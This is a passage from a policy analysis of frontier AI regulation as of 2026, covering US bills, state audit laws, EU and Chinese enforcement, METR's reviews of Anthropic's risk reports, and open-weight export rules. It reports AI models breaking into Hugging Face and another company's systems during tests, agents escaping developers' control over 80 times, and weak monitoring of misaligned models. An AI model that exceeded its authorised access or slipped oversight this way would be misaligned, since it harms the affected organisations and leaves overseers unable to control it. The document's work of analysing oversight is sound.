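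These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out false alarms, which reduce the value of a review. But the example shows that the same legal power can be ten times as valuable when the testers are good. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly concludes that requiring models to pass a government check before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

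### The Senate negotiations and other early proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing in 2025, before the Fable 5 dispute. Their bill, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have required government testing before a company could market an advanced model.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower law, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The law would help when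 a hosted model goes wrong, but it wouldn't give officials a chance to examine a model before release, and a shutdown order can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

The most closely watched talks were in the Senate, among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms from two Senate aides and two other people. The bill would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that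 decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have, or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would help officials who suspected carelessness but couldn't yet show that a model was dangerous. It would also bring back the word "reasonable", which the governors of California and New York had been unwilling to sign into law. The law might also be limited to certain risks. Cruz described his work with the other two senators as dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A law confined to those would not cover hacking, the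 ability that led the government to act in June.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a text, so his committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal still looked distant.

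Anthropic meanwhile circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. A statute can have that effect by replacing a broad power with a narrow one. Anthropic had been subject to the broad power in June, so it had an interest in a narrower one, although that doesn't make the limits wrong.

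### The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

By early December 2026, three more detailed proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the Senate talks.

| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | How the government could block a model |
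|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September | Not agreed | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Order against certain unsafe models; extent not agreed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Order against a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Decision by the commerce secretary |
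| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approval | Refusal to approve the release |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, it came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. Under the July version, as described in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for verification organisations. The under secretary would license these organisations, not the models. The Commerce Department could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model.

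*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this emergency power depended on the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. Such a threshold would probably have protected Fable 5 in June, because the public evidence against the model concerned software flaws that other models could also find. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might learn that officials considered its model too dangerous but be unable to look up which standard it had failed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

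The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would test a model before the company released it or deployed it internally, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also restrict development itself. It could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

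Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call that wait the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The timing also creates a legal difficulty, because for much of those 18 months the secretary could halt a model before the government had finished the standards that are supposed to guide such decisions.

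Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before any advanced model is released. *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) announced it on 3 December as a way to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also depend on private testers that barely exist yet. If Congress passed it before enough of them were ready, developers would have to wait for a tester as well as for a decision.

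None of these proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, while the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act have none.

### Appealing against a refusal

The Senate negotiators planned to let companies go to federal court, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process". Even without an appeal clause, a developer could usually challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic had less protection in June, because most export-control decisions are exempt from that act.

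A right to sue may still be of little use if the case takes a year. By then competitors will have released better models, and the company will have lost most of the benefit of releasing its own. Speed therefore matters more here than in most disputes over licences. Congress could make an emergency order expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act overnight but would have to produce evidence soon afterwards. Judges can examine classified material in private, so the need to keep dangerous capabilities secret wouldn't rule out a hearing.

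### What past interventions show

Governments can act quickly. US officials resolved both of their summer 2026 interventions in under three weeks, and filing in Beijing takes two months on average. Neither delay looks disastrous for a large company. But the US officials reviewed only a few models, with full cooperation from their developers, so thoroughly examining every frontier model could take much longer.

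The government's record looks worse on consistency, because it acted against Fable 5 but left other models on the market that had shown the same worrying abilities in Anthropic's own tests. Officials may have had secret evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous, but outsiders can't check. Officials also didn't publish their criteria for approving GPT-5.6, so the next developer can't learn much from that decision.

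An older European case shows that officials can act quickly and still explain their decisions. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company switched off ChatGPT there. The authority's published reasons included the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. It then listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Evidence about privacy is easier to publish than evidence about weapons or hacking, but the US government could still have described its procedure and the general type of risk without revealing how to exploit a flaw.

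No one knows how much harm these interventions prevented. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that allowed it. Americans could look at those countries to see what harm the delay had prevented. Fable 5, by contrast, went offline for everyone at once, so no country kept using the original version for comparison. The lack of a known disaster after its return doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary, because Anthropic had added a new filter by then.

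The American cases also can't show what a veto adds to testing. Britain's institute finds weaknesses that developers then fix, although it can't block a release. A veto makes a difference only when a developer wants to release a model despite an official warning, and the US has had no public case of that since June. Regulators could collect better evidence by recording each serious flaw a review finds, whether the developer fixed it, and whether the developer would have done so without the threat of a refusal. After a few dozen reviews, those records would give a rough estimate of how often a review prevents the release of a seriously flawed model, which is the p × d in the calculation above.

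## Who checks the developer

Testing a model before release can show what it can do, but not whether the developer guards the weights, reports its results honestly or lets its safety staff delay a launch, as its framework may promise. California relies largely on whistleblowers and the attorney general to find out. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside auditor. In the EU, the AI Office reads the developer's documents and can demand more. China's internet regulator reviews a company's test results and paperwork. The British and US governments test models, but neither has a law for checking whether developers keep their safety promises.

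### Testing a model and auditing a promise

A developer's framework might promise that outside biologists will spend three weeks before each release trying to get the model's help with a dangerous virus, and that a safety committee will see their findings before the launch. An evaluator measures how much the model helps, while an auditor checks whether the biologists had the full three weeks, whether they tested the version that customers later received, and whether the committee met in time.

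An audit and an evaluation can reach conflicting conclusions. If the company skips a required test but the model turns out to be harmless, an auditor would report a serious breach even though an evaluator would find nothing to report. If the company follows a weak framework exactly, it passes the audit even though the model may be dangerous. Commentators often blur the difference. CSIS, for example, discusses audits and evaluations together as "third-party evaluations".

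### The Illinois audit

Illinois's AI safety act requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which contains the duties to follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections and so appear to fall outside it.

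An auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents it has published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

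The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority;
- the methods used, the kind of information reviewed and the people involved;
- any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

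The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that they work. That is broadly right, but the auditor has no mandate to decide whether the processes are good enough.

An Illinois auditor would check a company against the document the company treats as its legal framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy could go unchecked. The company still couldn't legally lie about keeping that promise, because the ban on false statements covers how it manages catastrophic risk in general. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Anthropic's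 chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

### Audit duties that lawmakers dropped

California legislators also considered requiring audits. According to CSIS, they added a third-party audit requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The law requires large developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill as a whole became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

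New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. Cooley reports that the original act required an annual compliance audit and a published, redacted report, and that the March 2026 rewrite deleted both. CSIS attributes the loss of the audit requirement to fierce opposition and says it was absent from the signed text, but the governor signed two versions and CSIS doesn't specify which it means. Under either account, the law will not require an audit when it takes effect in January 2027.

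A Michigan bill would require audits, but CSIS considers it far from approval. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act also included an audit requirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Six leading companies have promised the White House that they will appoint outside auditors by the end of December 2026, more than a year before Illinois requires it.

### When a European signatory can skip outside evaluation

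The EU AI Act doesn't require outside evaluators, as CSIS notes, but the Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use them. A signatory is exempt if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". It may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

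This exception is realistic in a field with few qualified evaluators, but a company could qualify for it after a half-hearted search. It might offer poor terms or too little time, get no suitable applicants and proceed alone. The AI Office would have to check both whether and how the company searched.

The Code's evaluators test models but don't audit the company. Signatories must also assess whether they are following their own frameworks, and the AI Office is the outside body that reads the assessment. It sees the unredacted framework and the model report, which is more information than Illinois officials will receive. It can also interview a developer's representatives and have independent experts evaluate the model.

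### Enforcers and maximum fines

| Regime | Enforcer and main powers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general can sue; new state office can write rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
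| European Union | Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and request its restriction or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | No enforcer for frontier safety; Ofcom and the Information Commissioner act in their own fields | Online safety: 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million. Data protection: 4% or £17.5 million (the higher figure in each case) |
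| China | Internet regulator and other departments can refuse a filing, order corrections and suspend a service | No separate fine in the Interim Measures; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the personal information law |
| US federal export controls | Commerce Department can require a licence and punish breaches | Civil fine of $300,000 before inflation adjustment, or twice the value of the transaction, per violation; criminal penalties for wilful breaches |

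Only large developers face the state penalties, which apply if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaches its own framework. In Illinois, they also apply if it fails to get an audit. New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, and the rewrite cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

Victims and campaigners can't easily enforce these laws themselves if the attorney general does nothing. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. California's act has no express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties.

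The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving false information or refusing access to a model. When setting the amount, it must take into account the company's commitments under the Code, which gives signatories some protection. In China, officials enforcing the Interim Measures apply the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning and order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which could easily cost a chatbot company more than a fine.

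### A maximum fine against annual revenue

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. A repeat violation in Illinois or New York could cost it 32 minutes of revenue. The European maximum is 3%, or $1.5 billion, which is about 11 days of revenue.

| Annual revenue | California maximum for one violation | Same fine as a share of revenue | EU maximum |
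|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | €15 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

California's attorney general would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine for the larger company. Because the state's cap per violation doesn't rise with revenue, a maximum fine takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest of the "large" developers.

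The size of the fine also affects how useful an audit can be. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching early. If its chance of being caught and fined the maximum is one in ten, its expected loss is $100,000 in California and $150 million in the EU. Even if an audit made the maximum fine certain, the company would lose only $1 million under state law. Illinois must therefore rely mostly on what customers, investors and courts do after they read the auditor's report. The EU could deter the same company even if it caught only one breach in 30.

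These are maximums, and the European Commission would probably ask for much less in a first case. State officials can also use other laws, as California has shown.

### Enforcement so far

The first prominent complaint under S.B. 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber capability, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

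The dispute was about what the company had promised, so an auditor would have had to choose an interpretation before checking the facts. The dispute also gives companies a reason to write clearer promises, since a vague one can lead to a public accusation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

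The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not S.B. 53. Under those older laws, a judge can order the company to change its conduct, whereas the remedy in S.B. 53 is a capped fine. Penalties under the unfair-competition law are only $2,500 per violation, but a court may find a very large number of violations.

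The case is still close to what a compliance audit would examine. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the one about the subpoenas is true, even a state with investigative powers can struggle to learn what happened inside a company, which is a good argument for having an auditor there beforehand.

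No fine under S.B. 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The AI Office had announced no fines either, and had publicly gone no further than its requests for information and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. China's campaign against more than 14,000 non-compliant products covered all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence of how the authorities treat frontier developers.

### How outsiders grade the documents

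Researchers without legal powers have done some of the checking. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

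The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, used 100 yes-or-no indicators to grade what 13 companies disclosed about subjects such as training data, energy use and safety. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, but both the indicators and the group of companies changed between editions, so the fall may not mean that companies disclosed less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

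Both studies came out before S.B. 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline. If the law works as its supporters hope, later editions should show higher scores, especially for the companies that were furthest behind. But graders can only assess what a company writes down, so a company could raise its score by adding detailed promises and then ignoring them.

### What METR learned from withheld material

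METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has examined one company more closely. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that argues, among other things, that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems.

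METR's researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which includes material that the public one leaves out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

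Examples withheld from the public report persuaded the reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. A reader of the public report could therefore have judged the overall risk correctly while trusting the wrong safeguard. This matters for the next release because more capable models would remove the main reason for METR's agreement.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and couldn't check it against the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

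Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team better access, similar to an employee's. Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A regulator would want to know this because such thresholds are meant to trigger stronger precautions before the danger arrives.

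METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but the public could not examine the redacted evidence. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different view.

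Even preparing for a review can reveal mistakes. In the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during cyber tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed that the search had missed a set containing a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

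### Can an auditor be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges says he thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

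METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report, and in the second it anticipated changes that Anthropic was going to make to the text. But a reviewer can be honest about small faults and still hesitate over a finding that would end its access. A law is a better safeguard against developers misbehaving when no one can see them. Illinois requires a developer to have an auditor, although the developer can replace the one it has.

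The Illinois rules on independence mainly cover financial ties between the auditor and the developer. An auditor could not own shares in the developer but could audit former colleagues, though its report would have to disclose conflicts of interest. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to call a serious breach minor, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The state could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors or requiring developers to change them every few years, but the act provides for neither.

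### Few experts and many secrets

Requiring strict independence makes the shortage of experts worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six companies are looking for auditors by the end of December, so some may have to share the same few firms.

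The shortage is less serious for compliance audits than for testing. Checking whether a committee met before a launch, or who could copy the weights, is ordinary work for experienced auditors, but judging whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test requires specialists. An audit firm could hire a handful of them for such questions and use its own staff for the rest. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would also give new auditors some practice.

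Secrecy is the hardest problem in Illinois. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the public and the state receive a redacted report. DLA Piper finds that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Even with the developer's description of what it removed, officials can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

Developers have good reasons to hide some details, since a description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help a thief, and information about a model's training data could help a competitor. Those reasons are much weaker when only a few officials see the report in a secure room. The act already exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators could give the agency a right to read them without making them public. They could also let the auditor state,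 as METR did, whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

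## Publishing model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see most of the model's use. Rules about monitoring, filtering and withdrawal are designed for cases where a company controls users' access to the model, and with open weights there may be no such company. None of the governments discussed here bans publishing frontier weights outright. The European Union comes closest to restricting it, because a developer that follows the Code of Practice must find the risks acceptable before publishing.

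### What a developer gives up

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can often undo this by training the model further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance is not equipped for the resulting risks.

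Open models are also hard to trace. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without signing a contract or paying anyone. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

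### How each regime treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from its documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. This makes sense because published information can replace some paperwork for an ordinary model, but publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it safer. A signatory of the Code that wants to publish such a model can't honestly base its risk assessment on a filter that users will remove. If the model is safe only behind that filter, the company may sell access to it but should not release the weights.

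California, New York and Illinois treat open and closed models alike, so a developer must produce the same transparency report whether it sells access or gives the weights away. The revenue threshold may still favour open developers, because a company that gives away its best models can take longer to reach $500 million in annual revenue, the point at which heavier duties apply.

In China, publishing weights without running a public service seems to fall outside the filing procedure. But Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese developers' most advanced models (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026).

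The UK has no law on publishing model weights, and the voluntary US federal review excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt that model from the federal review.

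### US export rules on weights

Current US export law, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, exempts unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists posting on a public website as one way to meet this condition. A developer that uploads weights for everyone therefore seems to need no export licence, even though people in China or Russia can download them.

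The rule has exceptions. For example, certain computer files for making guns remain controlled even after someone posts them online. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, could try to add a similar exception for weights, but a developer would probably challenge it as a restriction on free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme.

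In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials were to refuse licences by default, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. An exception let companies from the US and certain allied countries export such weights to most destinations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American controls (BIS, 2025).

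The diffusion rule exempted open weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, even if they exceeded the compute threshold. The reasoning was that restricting a closed model isn't worthwhile if anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with parts of it. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, but the law firm Thompson Hine noted that a formal notice was still to come. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press wrote that BIS was still not enforcing the control on weights.

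BIS issued another major rule in November 2026. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern chips, chip manufacturing and data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. These measures could make the next Chinese model harder to train, but they don't withdraw weights that are already public.

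In December 2026, a developer could apparently publish model weights without an export licence. The government was not enforcing a general control on closed weights, but it could still restrict an individual company's closed model, as it had done with Anthropic's in June.

### Kimi K3 on an American server

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Suppose an American cloud company downloads them and sells access to the unchanged model from servers in Virginia. One of its customers, a travel website, uses the model to answer travellers' questions. Each company's duties depend on what it does with the model.

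| Company and activity | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes the weights | China: apparently no filing. EU, if the Act applies: basic duties, plus systemic-risk duties if K3 passed 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates it. US states, if their laws apply and K3 passed 10²⁶: a transparency report, and a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Moonshot runs a chatbot for the public in mainland China | Filing and security assessment |
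| American host sells access to the unchanged model in the US | No frontier duties under the state laws and no federal review; a separate agreement with Moonshot if it is a large hosting business |
| Travel website uses the hosted model | No duty under the frontier laws to test the model or tell travellers its origin |

The duty to negotiate with Moonshot comes from K3's licence, not a statute. The clause could also disqualify Moonshot from the EU's open-source exemption, which requires a licence open to everyone. The exemption would not apply anyway if K3 posed systemic risk.

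The American host can see requests and ban customers, but the frontier laws don't require it to test K3 or look for misuse. Moonshot may have to assess K3's risks, but it can't see the host's traffic. If the host bans a customer for planning a cyberattack, the customer can still download the weights and rent computers elsewhere.

The EU's one-third rule could change these duties if the host modified the model heavily. A host that offered K3 to the public in mainland China would need its own filing. Export law is less of a problem for the American host than it was for Anthropic, because BIS would struggle to call access to K3 an export when the weights are public.

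In September Sharma wrote that Trump administration officials were reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. They were also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports require a licence. That would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading K3. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, is already on the list, and an American company used one of its models in July.

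### The case for openness

That company was the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into. Safeguards stopped American models from helping it investigate, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Developers of closed models could give more defenders special access, but a victim can't always wait for approval during an attack.

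Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so patient data never reaches the developer. AISI adds that users can adapt such a model to a particular task and rely on a version that nobody can change or discontinue. Some safety research requires the weights. AISI's staff use them to study how models work internally, which outside researchers usually can't do with a closed model.

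Competition is a third benefit. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to train a frontier model, and that many can't rely entirely on expensive closed ones. It argues that shutting down American open models would push these users towards Chinese ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations supported an industry letter against broad restrictions. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in openness, since it sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

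Finally, open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June because of a decision made in Washington, and no government could have cut them off from a model already on their own servers. But Sharma observes that users of open models still depend on the developer for the next version, and often on cloud services or chips from the developer's country. Malaysia launched a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

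### The case for restriction

Critics of open release worry most that it can't be undone. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so an honest mistake in testing is much more harmful for an open model. That is a reason to test open models more thoroughly before release, but they get less testing than closed models under the federal scheme.

MacCarthy wants the government to assess open models as it does closed ones, and to ban only those that fail. Opponents say that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by training them further. This comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model controls the training service and can close the account of anyone who abuses it.

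The United States could enforce a ban on publishing model weights at least in part, because most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or rent computers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would not stop a determined foreign intelligence service, but it could deter ordinary criminals and would stop most businesses from using the model. It would also deprive defenders of the model, so someone would first have to prove that the model was dangerous enough to justify that loss.

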